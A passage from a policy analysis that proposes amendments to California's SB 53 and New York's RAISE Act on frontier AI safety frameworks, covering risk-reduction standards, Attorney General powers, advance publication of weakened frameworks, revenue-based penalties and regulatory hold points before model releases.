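| Independent internal advice | Require independent safety advice, and a report to the state if managers reject it | The same, with reports to the AI Office |
| Sanction | Set the maximum penalty as a share of revenue | None needed |

In the United States, the most effective change would probably be to the definition of a framework, which does not currently specify how far a framework must reduce risk. A March 2025 version of the RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, called for "reasonable protections and procedures" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. If legislators added those words to the current acts, the Attorney General could challenge the unreachable threshold immediately, because both acts already penalise a developer that does not publish a compliant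 document.

The same words would give DIGIT a standard of sufficiency to implement, and therefore a much better argument for setting minimum standards, even if the Legislature did not pass Gounardes's bill.

Other changes would build on existing duties. Developers must already keep the full text of redacted documents, so legislators would only need to give the Attorney General a right to read it. Large developers send California confidential summaries about internal use of their models, and could include any safety advice that managers had rejected. SB 53 provides for urgent court orders to protect whistleblowers, and both states could let the Attorney General seek similar orders against dangerous releases, as the first version of New York's law did.

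California could also copy a clause from the first version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, which required a company to write its protocol clearly enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have found it hard to defend the ambiguous passage in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Changing the deadline for publishing amendments would be equally simple. If developers had to publish any weakening of their frameworks 30 days before it took effect, instead of up to 30 days afterwards, employees, outside experts and officials would have a month to object before a model was released under the weaker terms. Developers should still be able to tighten a safeguard immediately.

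The EU's limit of 3 per cent of revenue is an obvious model for penalties. Under it, the company in the example, with $2 billion in revenue, could face a penalty of up to $60 million instead of $1 million.

Hold points would need the most preparation. In the version in the table, the developer would file its report 30 days before release, and the regulator could postpone the release until the developer had answered its questions. If the regulator had no questions, the release would go ahead. This power would be weaker than ONR's power to withhold consent, but it would let a small office concentrate on the most worrying models. The office would still need scientists who could recognise that a jump from 25 to 65 per cent in a volunteer trial was alarming, so legislators should fund those posts before creating the power.
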